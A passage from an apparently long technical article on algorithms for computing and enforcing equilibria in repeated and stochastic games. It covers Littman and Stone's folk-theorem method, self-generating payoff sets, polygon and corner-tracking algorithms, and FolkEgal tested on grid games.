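| 5 | R | 2 | 2 |

The automaton ignores deviations from B and R, since they only hurt the player who makes them. A column player who deviates in every A round gets 3, 0, 4, 4, 4 and averages 3, compared with 3.5 for keeping to the schedule. Each deviation earns the player 1 more in that round but adds a round in which the player earns nothing.

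The punishment deters the column player but does little for the row player, who gets 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and averages only 1.2 if the deviations happen anyway. The players could protect the row player better by returning to state 1 after the punishment and replaying the missed A round. A column player who kept deviating would then alternate between 3 and 0 and never reach the B rounds. This does not create the loophole described above, because only a deviation in state 1 leads to a punishment, so no player can use a punishment to skip the B rounds.

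### Why the repeated game is easier than the single round

All these steps take polynomial time. The linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and the number of pairs to check is less than half the square of the number of outcomes. The schedule and the punishments may last for exponentially many rounds, but their lengths are computed by simple arithmetic on the payoffs and the minimax values, so the counters need only polynomially many digits.

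No polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game played once. The difficulty of this problem was a well-known open question when Littman and Stone published their algorithm. Andersen and Conitzer (2013) recount in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* that later work showed the problem to be PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of fixed-point problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

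An equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game is easier to find than an equilibrium of a single round. In a one-shot equilibrium, each player's strategy has to be a best reply to the other's, so neither can be computed without the other. One could guess which actions each player uses with positive probability and then solve for the probabilities, but a player with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible sets of actions to try. In the repeated game, each player's minimax value can be computed with a separate linear program, and the target play does not have to consist of best replies within a round, because the threat of punishment deters players from deviating. Repeating a one-shot equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the repeated game has all the equilibria that are hard to find, along with many others, some of which are easy to find.

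Few algorithms in artificial intelligence had taken advantage of this. According to Burkov and Chaib-draa, most multi-agent algorithms for repeated games settle on stationary behaviour, in which an agent draws its action from the same distribution whatever has happened before. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect forever. They name Littman and Stone's algorithm as an exception.

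### Godfather and partners that learn

The algorithm returns one strategy for each player, and each strategy is a good choice only against the other. A partner that has not run the algorithm would have to learn from experience that cooperating is in its interest. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2002), published before the algorithm, Littman and Stone tested whether a simple learning program could do this.

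Littman and Stone were motivated by radio spectrum auctions in the United States, where the law treats explicit communication between bidders as collusion, but bidders can still threaten each other through their bids. In one of their examples, two bidders compete every day for two items, each worth $4 to either bidder. An uncontested item sells for $1, so the buyer gains $3. If both bid for an item, its price rises to $3 and one of them wins it at random, for an expected gain of $0.50 each. If each bids for a different item, both gain $3. A bidder who bids for both items while the other bids for only one gains $3.50, and if both bid for both items, they gain $1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and threats about the next day's auction can sustain an arrangement where each bids for one item.

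Their strategy for such games, Godfather, chooses one combination of actions that gives both players more than their minimax values and starts by playing its own part. If the partner plays its part in one round, Godfather cooperates in the next. Otherwise, it plays its attack strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this amounts to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

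Godfather's partners in the experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term payoff from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One version had no memory of earlier moves. The other stored its own last move and kept separate estimates for each possible last move. Both chose at random in a tenth of the rounds to explore. Each run lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone recorded the average payoff over the last 5,000. They repeated every pairing 100 times.

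In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Pairs of Q-learners ended up close to mutual defection, averaging about 1.2. Godfather averaged 2.947 against the Q-learner with memory, the only pairing to reach roughly the payoff of mutual cooperation. It averaged only 1.383 against the Q-learner without memory, and the results varied widely from run to run.

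Memory matters because a learner that defects gets 5 immediately and is punished only in the next round, when Godfather defects. If the learner doesn't remember its last move, it can't connect the low payoff with what it did, and it sees only that defecting yields more than cooperating in any given round. A learner with memory can work out that defecting once and then cooperating again gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. The Q-learners weighted the next round by 0.9, so the loss counted as 2.7 and cooperation was slightly better.

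A threat isn't always the best way to lead a learner. Littman and Stone also tested Bully, which always plays the action that serves it best, assuming its partner will adapt. In a coordination game where both players do best by cooperating but defecting is safer, Bully always cooperated. It averaged 2.85 with either learner, while Godfather averaged 2.805 with the learner that had memory and 1.387 with the one that did not. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to any fixed action is to defect, Bully defected and averaged about 1.2.

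Godfather is more limited than the later algorithm because it targets a single outcome. In the example game it could target (A,A) or (B,B), but not a rotation between them. In other games it would have no target at all. Suppose it takes two neighbours to run a shared machine, and each run does a job worth 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Either neighbour can stay at home and earn 1 instead. No single outcome gives both more than 1, but if they take turns they average 2.5 each. Littman and Stone's search would find this rotation when it checked pairs of outcomes.

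### Games too large for linear programming

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow. In some search and security games, a player has so many possible plans that solving even one zero-sum game is impractical, and in others it takes effort to determine the payoffs of each outcome. Andersen and Conitzer avoid the linear programs by not requiring the harshest possible punishment. A threat only has to make deviating unprofitable, and in many games a punishment chosen at random is harsh enough.

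Their algorithm picks k of the punisher's actions at random and has the punisher play each with equal probability. The most that the other player can earn against this mixture is that player's punishment value. After doing the same with the roles reversed, the algorithm goes through the game's outcomes until it finds one that gives both players at least their punishment values. The players repeat that outcome forever, but if one deviates, the other plays the punishing mixture from then on. If the algorithm finds such an outcome, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, by the same argument as in the folk theorem.

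To see why this often works, suppose every payoff in the table is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Against a mixture of many actions, each of the deviator's actions earns an average of many random numbers. This average is usually close to 1/2, and even the best action is unlikely to earn much more. About a quarter of all outcomes give both players more than 1/2, so the algorithm should soon find a suitable one.

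Andersen and Conitzer make this precise. With n actions per player, the probability that either punishment value exceeds w is at most

2n e^(−2k(w − 1/2)²).

If n = 1,000, mixing k = 41 actions keeps both punishment values below 0.9 with a probability of more than 99.5%. One outcome in a hundred gives both players more than 0.9, so 528 fresh outcomes have a more than 99.5% chance of including at least one. The algorithm therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time after reading about 83,000 of the table's two million payoffs, or roughly 4%. In larger games it needs a smaller fraction.

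Real games are less random than this. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium must give each player exactly its minimax value, and random punishments are unlikely to hold both players to those values. Andersen and Conitzer therefore suggest running the linear-programming method at the same time and stopping when either method finishes, which at worst doubles the work. They compared this combination with linear programming alone on 18 families of two-player games from a standard collection of game generators. The combination was faster on eight families, including random games and wars of attrition, and slower on ten, several of which were zero-sum or close to it.

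The method also gives no control over the target. In the example game with k = 1, each player's punishment is a single random action, and seven of the nine possible combinations lead to an equilibrium. The method fails when both players draw A, for example, because the row player could then earn 8 while being punished and the column player could earn 3, and no outcome gives them both that much. If both draw R, the punishment values are (0,0) and every outcome qualifies, so the algorithm may return perpetual refusal. The algorithm considers only single outcomes, so it can never return the egalitarian rotation or any other turn-taking. An agent that cares about fairness could keep the random punishments and search more carefully for a target, but this would require reading more of the table.

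### Partners who can leave

So far neither player could choose another partner, and the minimax values have set the lowest payoffs they might accept. A player who can find another partner can insist on more. *General Matching Games* (Garrido-Lucero and Laraki, 2025) studies markets in which agents, such as hospitals and doctors, choose their partners and also play a game with them, such as settling on salaries and working hours.

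An outside offer adds a constraint to the search for a target. Suppose the column player in the example game could earn 3.2 a round with someone else. To keep the column player, the row player must accept a schedule with 4 − 2t ≥ 3.2, so t can be at most 2/5. This limit excludes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets and strict alternation, but not the egalitarian target. The row player does best by playing A twice in every five rounds, which gives (4.4, 3.2). One round of refusal is still enough to enforce this schedule, because the column player can gain only 1 by deviating and has an advantage of 3.2.

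In a market, an outside option such as 3.2 can't be taken as given, because what another partner would offer depends on that partner's own alternatives. The matches and the payoffs therefore have to be worked out together. In the one-to-one model that Garrido-Lucero and Laraki build on, agents on one side of the market propose to those on the other, and agents who propose to the same partner compete as in a second-price auction, where the winner has to match the runner-up's best offer. The pairs then renegotiate within the limits set by everyone's outside options.

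The 2025 paper extends this model to hospitals with several doctors and to roommate markets, in which any two agents may pair up. The goal is to find allocations that are *core stable*, meaning that no agent would rather be alone and no group could all do better by leaving their partners and joining together. Such allocations do not always exist, and roommate markets can lack them even when the agents play no game. Garrido-Lucero and Laraki identify conditions under which they exist. When the agents play finite games with mixed strategies, the paper's algorithms take time polynomial in the number of agents and the number of actions per agent. An appendix covers infinitely repeated games between partners.

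## Computing every enforceable payoff when the future is discounted

Littman and Stone's algorithm relies on players caring only about their long-run average payoffs, so that a long enough punishment cancels any one-round gain. With a discount factor δ below 1, even a permanent punishment reduces the present value of a player's payoffs by only a limited amount, and some one-round gains are larger than that.

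Under average payoffs, the threat of refusal could keep the row player choosing A forever while the column player chose B, for a payoff of (0,3). With discounting, this outcome can't be enforced however patient the players are, because the row player gains by switching to B even once, and refusal can't deter a player who is already getting 0.

The length of a punishment also affects which outcomes it can sustain. Suppose the players want (A,A) in every round. If one round of refusal follows each deviation, a column player who deviates gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it keeps to the plan only if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. If refusal is permanent, it loses 2 in every later round. That loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is enough to deter the deviation if δ ≥ 1/3. To find everything that players can enforce, we therefore need the harshest punishment they would actually carry out.

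That punishment can be milder than the minimax value. Players who discount lose something by punishing, so they need a reward for it, and the reward may benefit the deviator too. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, give an example with two firms that each choose low, medium or high output:

| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
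| **Firm 1: L** | 16, 9 | 3, 13 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 21, 1 | 10, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 9, 0 | 5, −4 | −5, −15 |

Firm 2 can hold firm 1's payoff to 0 by choosing H. But at δ = 0.4, the worst equilibrium for firm 1 gives it about 0.43. In that equilibrium, firm 1 starts with M and firm 2 with H. Firm 2 gets 0 in that round and could get 4 by choosing M, so it will choose H only if it expects at least 6 a round afterwards. Every equilibrium that gives firm 2 that much also gives firm 1 at least 2.58.

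Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, organised the theory around such worst equilibria. An optimal penal code contains each player's worst equilibrium. The players then need only one path to follow and one punishment path for each of them. Anyone who deviates, even from a punishment, starts their own punishment path from the beginning. In the example game, permanent refusal is the worst equilibrium for both players and gives them 0. In other games, finding the worst equilibria is circular, because they determine what players can enforce, and we need to know what players can enforce to find them.

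### Today's payoff and a promise

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a method that avoids this problem. The paper covers games in which players observe each other imperfectly, but the method is simpler when everyone sees every move.

Let W be a set of payoff combinations that the players might promise each other from the next round on, and let Pᵢ(W) be the lowest payoff for player i in W. If the players choose actions a, player i gets gᵢ(a) in that round and could have gained at most hᵢ(a) by deviating. The set W supports a payoff combination v if there are actions a and a promise w in W such that, for every player i,

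vᵢ = (1 − δ)gᵢ(a) + δwᵢ,

δ(wᵢ − Pᵢ(W)) ≥ (1 − δ)hᵢ(a).

The equation splits the payoff into today's part and the promised part. The inequality requires that a deviator lose at least as much later as it gains now. We need to check only the worst punishment in W, because if a milder one would deter the player, the worst one will too.

The operator B turns W into the set B(W) of all combinations that W supports, along with any mixtures of them. If every combination in W is also in B(W), theorists call W self-generating, and everything in it is an equilibrium payoff. To deliver a combination from such a set, the players choose the actions that support it and promise each other a combination from the same set, which they deliver in the same way, and so on forever. After a deviation, they do the same starting from the combination that is worst for the deviator. No single deviation then benefits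 the deviator, and in discounted games with bounded payoffs, this means that a longer plan of deviations doesn't either. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* (Yeltekin, Cai and Judd, 2017) also uses this principle in extending the method to games with changing states.

The set of all equilibrium payoffs, V, satisfies B(V) = V. To find it, we start with a set that must contain V, such as the set W₀ of all feasible payoffs, and apply B repeatedly. A larger set allows better rewards and harsher punishments, so it supports every payoff that a smaller set inside it supports. Since V lies inside W₀, V = B(V) lies inside B(W₀), and the same argument applies at every later step. The sets therefore shrink without losing any equilibrium payoffs. The limit is self-generating, so it contains only equilibrium payoffs.

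### The thresholds in the example game

In the example game, the worst punishment is 0 at every step. To give up its extra point at (A,A), the column player needs a promise of at least

w₂ ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The column player can never get more than 4 a round, which it receives when the players always choose project B. The required promise is above 4 whenever δ is below 0.2, so (A,A) is never playable there. The other outcomes in which a player chooses A also require larger promises than the game can provide, which leaves only project B and refusal. At δ = 0.2, the players can carry out project A once if they choose project B forever after, which gives (6.8, 2.4). As δ rises, the required promise falls and the players can choose project A more often. Once δ reaches 1/3, the required promise is at most 2, which the column player gets from (A,A) itself, so the players can choose project A in every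 round.

These thresholds are low. If we read δ as the probability that the game continues after each round, the players meet 1.25 times on average when δ is 0.2, and 1.5 times when δ is 1/3.

To see the operator at work, take δ = 1/4, so that the column player needs a promise of at least 3. The starting set is the quadrilateral with corners (0,0), (8,2), (2,4) and (0,3). Among the promises that give the column player 3, the best for the row player is (5,3). The most that (A,A) can give the row player is therefore

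¾(8,2) + ¼(5,3) = (7.25, 2.25),

and the corner (8,2) disappears after one application. The corner (0,3) disappears more slowly. Because refusal requires no reward, (R,R) followed by a promise of (0,3) supports (0, 0.75). The next application reduces this to about (0, 0.19), and after ten applications it is (0, 0.000003). The sets close in on the triangle with corners (0,0), (7.25, 2.25) and (2,4).

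The players can achieve (7.25, 2.25) with a lottery that both can see. They play (A,A), and the lottery then determines whether they start again from (A,A), with probability 4/7, or play (B,B) forever, with probability 3/7. The lottery's expected payoff is (5,3), as required. If the column player deviates from A, both players refuse forever. The column player is therefore exactly indifferent between complying and deviating, because deviating would give it 3 today and nothing later, which is also worth 2.25.

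### Polygons and linear programs

A computer needs a compact way to store these sets. *Computing Supergame Equilibria* (Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, 2003) assumes public randomization: all players observe a lottery before each round and can base their choices on it. The lottery fills any gaps between enforceable payoffs, so with two players the program can describe each set by how far it extends in each of L directions spaced evenly around a circle.

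At each step, the algorithm solves a linear program for every direction and every combination of actions. Each linear program finds the promise w that moves the payoff pair (1 − δ)g(a) + δw as far as possible in that direction, provided that w lies within the current polygon and neither player gains by deviating. The farthest point across all action combinations sets the next polygon's boundary in that direction. For the direction of the row player's payoff in the example game, the algorithm would select (A,A) with the promise (5,3) and move the boundary from 8 to 7.25.

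Coleman and Sargent run this algorithm in a programming notebook on a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 9, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. With δ = 0.75 and 64 directions, each player's lowest payoff in the set, which serves as the punishment, is 2.71 after 10 steps, 2.98 after 20 and almost exactly 3 after 60. The starting set contains payoffs below 3 that no equilibrium gives, so the threats used in the early steps are too harsh. As the algorithm removes these payoffs, the threats weaken and support fewer outcomes.

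The result is an outer polygon, which may be slightly too large. Payoffs outside it are not enforceable, but a payoff just inside its boundary may not be enforceable either. Judd and colleagues also compute an inner polygon. They shrink the outer one by two or three percent and check whether the smaller set is self-generating. If it is, every payoff in it is enforceable, and they can enlarge it by applying a conservative version of the operator. The true boundary lies between the two polygons, so the gap between them bounds the error, as Yeltekin and colleagues point out. An agent that needs to be sure its target payoff is enforceable should choose it from the inner polygon.

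The check can fail even when the outer polygon is accurate. In one of Abreu and Sannikov's games, one cooperative outcome gives the players 400 and 530, and another gives them 530 and 400. The player who gets 400 could get 1,100 by deviating. At δ = 0.6, that player needs a promised future payoff of about 467 to cooperate. Repeating the same outcome offers only 400, so the players can cooperate only by moving between the two outcomes. The enforceable payoffs form a thin triangle with corners (0,0), (490,440) and (440,490). If this triangle is shrunk by two percent, it is not self-generating. Abreu and Sannikov prove that it is enough for the shrunken set to lie within the combined results of several applications of the operator, which is a weaker test. In this game, their procedure finished in 31 steps and less than a tenth of a second.

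### Keeping only a few corners

With two players, a program can also store the corners of the set directly, but their number can grow with every application of B. In a game with nine outcomes, the theoretical limit after ten applications is 9¹¹, or about 31 billion corners.

Abreu and Sannikov show that nearly all of these corners are unnecessary. Every corner of the final set comes either from repeating one outcome forever or from a promise that leaves at least one player indifferent between complying and deviating. To see why, suppose a corner v comes from actions a and a promise w, and both players strictly prefer to comply. We can then move the promise slightly from w towards v without tempting either player to deviate. This gives an enforceable payoff pair z slightly beyond v on the line from w through v. Since v lies between w and z, and both are enforceable, v cannot be a corner.

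Each combination of actions therefore generates at most four corners, and a closer argument reduces the limit to three. In the example game, V can have at most 27 corners, and at δ = 1/4 it has three. The algorithm applies this result at every step by keeping only the repeated outcomes and the promises that leave someone indifferent. This could discard a point needed later. Abreu and Sannikov prevent this by starting from punishments at least as harsh as the true ones and never making them harsher. They prove that the sets still converge to V.

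With M combinations of actions, each step takes on the order of M log M operations, compared with at least ML² for the linear programs. Abreu and Sannikov tested both methods on a market where two firms each choose from 15 quantities, with δ = 0.8. Both programs stopped when a step changed the set by less than 0.0001. Abreu and Sannikov's method took eight steps and 0.34 seconds, while the linear-programming method took 48 steps and 6 minutes 51 seconds. They call the comparison crude because the programs were written in different languages, but language alone can't explain a thousandfold difference.

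The stopping rule is also a poor measure of accuracy. Enclosing a circle of radius r with L directions leaves an error of about rπ²/(2L²). The set in this test has a radius of about 3 and the linear-programming run used 72 directions, so the error could be near 0.003 even though the last steps changed almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.00001 would take more than a thousand directions.

Tracking corners also shows how the players behave. Each corner comes with an action for each player and a promise that mixes at most two other corners, so the players can follow an automaton with one state per corner. In the table of outputs above, low output by both firms gives them 16 and 9. At δ = 0.3, firm 2 needs a promise of about 9.33 to choose low output, which is more than the 9 it gets from repeating this outcome, so the firms have to move among three outcomes by lottery. At δ = 0.4, firm 2 needs only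 6, and both firms can choose low output forever. Once the program identifies which constraints bind, it can often write the corners as the solution to a system of equations. For δ = 0.4, the exact solution matched the numerical one to twelve decimal places.

Both methods consider only strategies in which players don't secretly randomise, so they can miss equilibria in games like the coin-guessing one, where an unpredictable opponent can punish more harshly. The two-player bound on corners fails with more players. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020), which is mainly about games with states, gives an example with infinitely many corners. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) adapts the approach to players who see only a noisy signal of each other's moves.

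### Without a shared lottery

Two agents may have no lottery that they both trust. Berg and Kitti (2012), in *Equilibrium Paths in Discounted Supergames*, compute what players can enforce without one, using fixed sequences of moves. They show that every enforceable sequence consists of overlapping fragments, called elementary subpaths. Each fragment begins with one round of play and ends as soon as that round no longer restricts later play.

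The example game at δ = 1/4 has a simple fragment of this kind. After (A,A), the column player needs a promise of 3. If (B,B) comes next, that round alone contributes ¾ × 4 = 3, so any equilibrium can follow. If (A,A) comes next, it contributes only 1.5, and the remaining rounds would have to be worth 6 each, which is impossible. None of the other outcomes works either, so project B must always follow project A. The best sequence for the row player alternates between the two projects, starting with A, and gives (6.8, 2.4). Without a lottery, the row player cannot get the 7.25 from the previous calculation.

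Berg and Kitti's algorithm finds these fragments by extending sequences one round at a time and updating the required promise. It discards a sequence when the promise becomes too large to keep. If the list of fragments is finite, a graph can represent all the equilibrium sequences, with arrows showing which moves may follow which. They apply the algorithm to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. At δ = 0.5, the graph is small. It allows the players to take turns exploiting each other, but after a round of mutual cooperation they can defect together only if they then cooperate forever.

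The amount of computation rises quickly as players become more patient. With each extra round, the number of possible sequences grows by a factor of about 1.32 at δ = 0.51 and more than doubles at δ = 0.58, where the graph has over a hundred nodes. For more patient players, the search may have to stop before it has found every fragment. Everything it has found is still enforceable, and the missing sequences are ones in which some player comes close to deviating.

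Fixed sequences also leave gaps between payoffs, which can form fractal patterns. The example game has such gaps at δ = 0.4, even though the players can then enforce any sequence of projects A and B. The first round carries 60% of the weight, so project A gets a weight of at least 0.6 if the sequence starts with A and at most 0.4 if it starts with B. The payoff (5,3) needs a weight of 0.5, so no fixed sequence gives it. These gaps close at δ = 1/2.

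An agent with a higher δ can hit its target exactly by tracking how much of project A it still owes. For the egalitarian target, t = 1/4, at δ = 0.9, players who owe a share s before a round owe (s − 0.1)/0.9 after playing A and s/0.9 after playing B. They play A whenever s is at least 1/4 and B otherwise. The sequence begins A, B, B, B, B, A, and s stays between about 0.17 and 0.28. From any round on, the row player can expect between 3 and 3.67 and the column player between 3.44 and 3.67, so neither ever faces a very unequal future. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves more generally that if every player gets more at the target than in their worst stage-game equilibrium, sufficiently patient players have a fixed sequence that gives exactly the target payoff and keeps all later payoffs close to it.

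Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, approximate the enforceable payoffs with a method that works with or without a lottery. They enclose these payoffs in one large box, divide it into smaller boxes and discard those that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff. The user can make the approximation as precise as needed by using smaller boxes. The method also extracts strategies as finite automata.

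### Choosing a target as patience changes

Once the program has a polygon of enforceable payoffs, it can choose a target by checking the corners and edges with the same formulas that Littman and Stone's algorithm uses for pairs of outcomes. The table below gives the results for the example game with a public lottery and (0,0) as the threat point.

| Target | δ below 0.2 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.25 | δ of 1/3 or more |
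|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 2, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2, 4 | 5.06, 2.98 | 5.27, 2.91 | 5.6, 2.8 |
| Nash bargaining | 2, 4 | 6.8, 2.4 | 7, 2.33 | 7, 2.33 |
| Largest total | 2, 4 | 6.8, 2.4 | 7.25, 2.25 | 8, 2 |

When δ is below 0.2, the players have nothing to bargain over, because (2,4) is better for both of them than any other payoff they can enforce. At δ = 0.2 a long stretch of the efficient edge suddenly becomes enforceable, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets start to differ. The stretch then grows until it covers the whole edge at δ = 1/3. Until then, its end nearest the row player's favourite outcome is at (5 + 9δ, 3 − 3δ). The Nash target stops moving at δ = 2/9, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky target keeps moving because the row player's best enforceable payoff keeps rising. An agent could instead measure fractions against the row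 player's best feasible payoff, 8, which would keep the Kalai–Smorodinsky target at (5.6, 2.8) from δ = 0.2. However, the agent would then be basing the target on a payoff that can't be enforced until δ = 1/3.

Pearce and colleagues prove that the set of equilibrium payoffs grows with δ under certain conditions, but a larger set doesn't help everyone. The column player gets 4 when the players are too impatient for project A, and less than 4 under every target in the table once they are patient enough. This includes the egalitarian target, although the egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic. That property holds when players can throw payoffs away. If they could do so here, equal advantages would mean (2,2) at low δ, and the column player would gain once the players were patient enough for project A.

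The lottery also means that a target with equal expected payoffs can turn out unequal in practice. At δ = 0.2, the players can reach (3.5, 3.5) by drawing lots once. With probability 5/16 they play project A in the first round and project B afterwards, and otherwise they play project B from the start. After the draw, the row player gets either 6.8 or 2. Strict alternation has a milder version of this problem. At δ = 0.25, the players get (6.8, 2.4) if they start with A and (3.2, 3.6) if they start with B, and a fair coin toss for the first turn makes the average (5, 3).

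All these calculations assume that the agent knows δ. A target at the edge of the enforceable set has no margin for error, because it leaves the column player indifferent between complying and deviating. If the agent plans for δ = 0.25 but the column player's δ is 0.24, the column player needs a promise of 3.17 to comply and gets only 3, so it deviates. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium across a range of discount factors, which an agent needs if it can't observe its partner's discount factor.

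Fixed rotations in the example game have this property, and those that use project A more often require more patience. With permanent refusal as the threat, the egalitarian rotation A, B, B, B holds for every δ above about 0.201, and strict alternation holds above 0.215. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rotation A, A, B, A, B needs at least 0.290, and the Nash rotation, with five rounds of A and one of B, needs 0.332. An agent unsure of its partner's patience therefore has a practical reason to prefer the egalitarian rotation, whichever division it considers fair.

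## Cooperative targets in games with changing states

In the games so far, the players faced the same payoff table in every round, but often a move also changes what the players can do next. For instance, two robots in a narrow corridor have different options once one has stepped aside. A stochastic game describes such situations with a set of states. In each state, the players' actions determine the payoffs for that step and the probability of each possible next state.

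In principle, one could list every strategy for such a game in a table and run Littman and Stone's algorithm on it. But a player with five actions in each of 100 states has about 10⁷⁰ strategies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. FolkEgal, which Munoz de Cote and Littman published in 2008, works with the states directly instead.

### How FolkEgal finds its target

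FolkEgal treats each play of the stochastic game as one round of an infinitely repeated game. Each round begins in the same fixed state and continues after each step with probability δ, so δ acts as a discount factor within the round. The players care about their average payoff per round. The folk theorem for average payoffs therefore applies, and players can punish a deviation in one round during the rounds that follow.

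The algorithm first computes the threat point. Holding a player to its minimax value is still a zero-sum game, but the game now has states, so the algorithm solves it by value iteration. It starts with a guess at what each state is worth to the player. For each state, it builds a small table that adds the immediate payoff from each pair of actions to δ times the expected worth of the next state. It solves this table as a zero-sum game and uses the result as its new guess. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so at δ = 0.95 about 45 sweeps reduce it to a tenth of its initial size. Doing this for each player gives both minimax values and the strategies that enforce them. The answer is approximate because exact equilibria of stochastic games can require unlimited precision.

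To find a target, FolkEgal treats the two players as a single planner who controls both of them and maximizes

w × (player 1's payoff) + (1 − w) × (player 2's payoff).

With only one decision-maker, the game becomes a Markov decision process, a planning problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Each weight w produces a joint plan whose payoffs lie on the boundary of the feasible set. The egalitarian solution is usually the point where this boundary crosses the line of equal advantages, so the algorithm needs weights that lead to that point.

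It begins with the best plan for player 2 (w = 0), whose payoffs we can call L, and the best plan for player 1 (w = 1), whose payoffs we can call R. If both points lie on the same side of the line, one of them is already the egalitarian solution. Otherwise the search repeats these steps:

1. Find the weight at which L and R are worth the same to the planner.
2. Solve the planning problem for that weight.
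3. If no plan is worth more than L and R, the segment between them is part of the boundary. The players can reach the point where it crosses the line by rotating between the two plans from round to round.
4. Otherwise, call the new point P. It replaces L or R, whichever is on the same side of the line.

The example game is a stochastic game with one state. L is (2,4), R is (8,2), and both are worth 3.5 at w = 1/4. No outcome is worth more at that weight, so the search stops after one step and returns (3.5, 3.5).

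### Why the search is short

Munoz de Cote and Littman show that the algorithm doesn't need to find every edge of the boundary, which would be impractical in games with many states because the number of edges can be enormous.

When the planner finds L, it also establishes that no feasible payoffs lie beyond a certain line through L, and the same holds for R. These two lines and the segment LR form a triangle, which contains the unexplored part of the boundary between L and R. Once the planner has found P, it knows that nothing lies beyond the line through P parallel to LR. This line cuts the triangle into a smaller triangle at the top, which the search can discard, and a trapezoid below. The next triangle to search lies inside the trapezoid. It is as tall as the trapezoid, and its base lies along the shorter of the two parallel sides, so it covers at most half of the trapezoid. The area therefore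 at least halves with each step. (A closer calculation shows that it falls to a quarter or less, so the bound below is generous.)

A small area guarantees a small error. The first two lines are horizontal and vertical, so they meet at a right angle, and this angle only widens as the search continues. LR is therefore always the triangle's longest side. The triangle's height h can't exceed the length b of that side, so its area, bh/2, is at least h²/2. If the algorithm stops and takes the best point on LR, the smaller advantage falls short of the best possible one by at most h, which is at most √(2 × area). Starting from area ν, the area after T steps is at most ν/2ᵀ, and the error is at most ε once

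T ≥ log₂(2ν/ε²).

In the example game, the starting triangle has an area of 6, so reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes at most 17 steps. Making the result a hundred times more accurate would add only about 13 steps. FolkEgal then enforces the target with the same kind of punishments as Littman and Stone's algorithm.

### Five grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five games in which two players move around a small grid. At each step, a player either moves one cell and loses 1 point or stands still and loses nothing. A player who reaches a goal earns 100 points and ends the round for both players, but both score if they reach goals at the same time. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin toss decides who gets it. The round continues after each step with probability 0.95.

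The table gives each player's expected payoff under FolkEgal and three other methods, with one number where both players get the same. In the defensive method, each player prepares for the worst its partner could do. In the optimistic method, each assumes that its partner will help. The third method computes a correlated equilibrium in each state, which means the players receive coordinated recommendations and neither can gain by departing from its own while the other follows.

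| Grid game | Defensive | Optimistic | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 45.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 88.3 and 43.7 | 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0 | −20 | 68.2 and 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −200 | 32.1 and 42.1 | 37.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma grid, each player can head for a shared goal in the centre, two steps away, or for a private goal at the side, three steps away. Each player does better by rushing to the centre, whatever the other does. But if both rush, each wins the coin toss only half the time and averages 46.5. The correlated-equilibrium method recommends that both players rush to the centre.

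Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to their private goals and keep the shared goal in the centre as a threat, but it found a slightly better plan. One player waits beside the shared goal until the other is about to reach its private goal, and then both enter at once. The player at the shared goal avoids the penalty for one move and gets 89.3, while the other gets 88.3, the same as if both had gone to their private goals. They swap roles every round and average 88.8. Under the grid's rules, a player who entered the shared goal early would get about 94. But one later round in which both rushed to the centre would lower that player's payoff by about 42, so the threat is more than enough to deter this.

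In chicken, both players prefer a central path that only one can take first. The correlated-equilibrium method gives the centre to one player and sends the other through a side passage that blocks half of all attempts to pass. Under FolkEgal, the first player through the centre waits beside the goal for the second. Compared with the correlated equilibrium, the favoured player earns 4.7 less and the other earns 39.9 more.

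In the compromise grid, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Optimistic players walk into each other until the round ends, after 20 steps on average, which explains their payoff of −20. The correlated-equilibrium method found a plan that surprised Munoz de Cote and Littman. One player blocks the second player's goal by standing in it, while the second walks past and waits in a corner until the first moves away. FolkEgal's plan is quicker, and both players reach their goals together in five steps.

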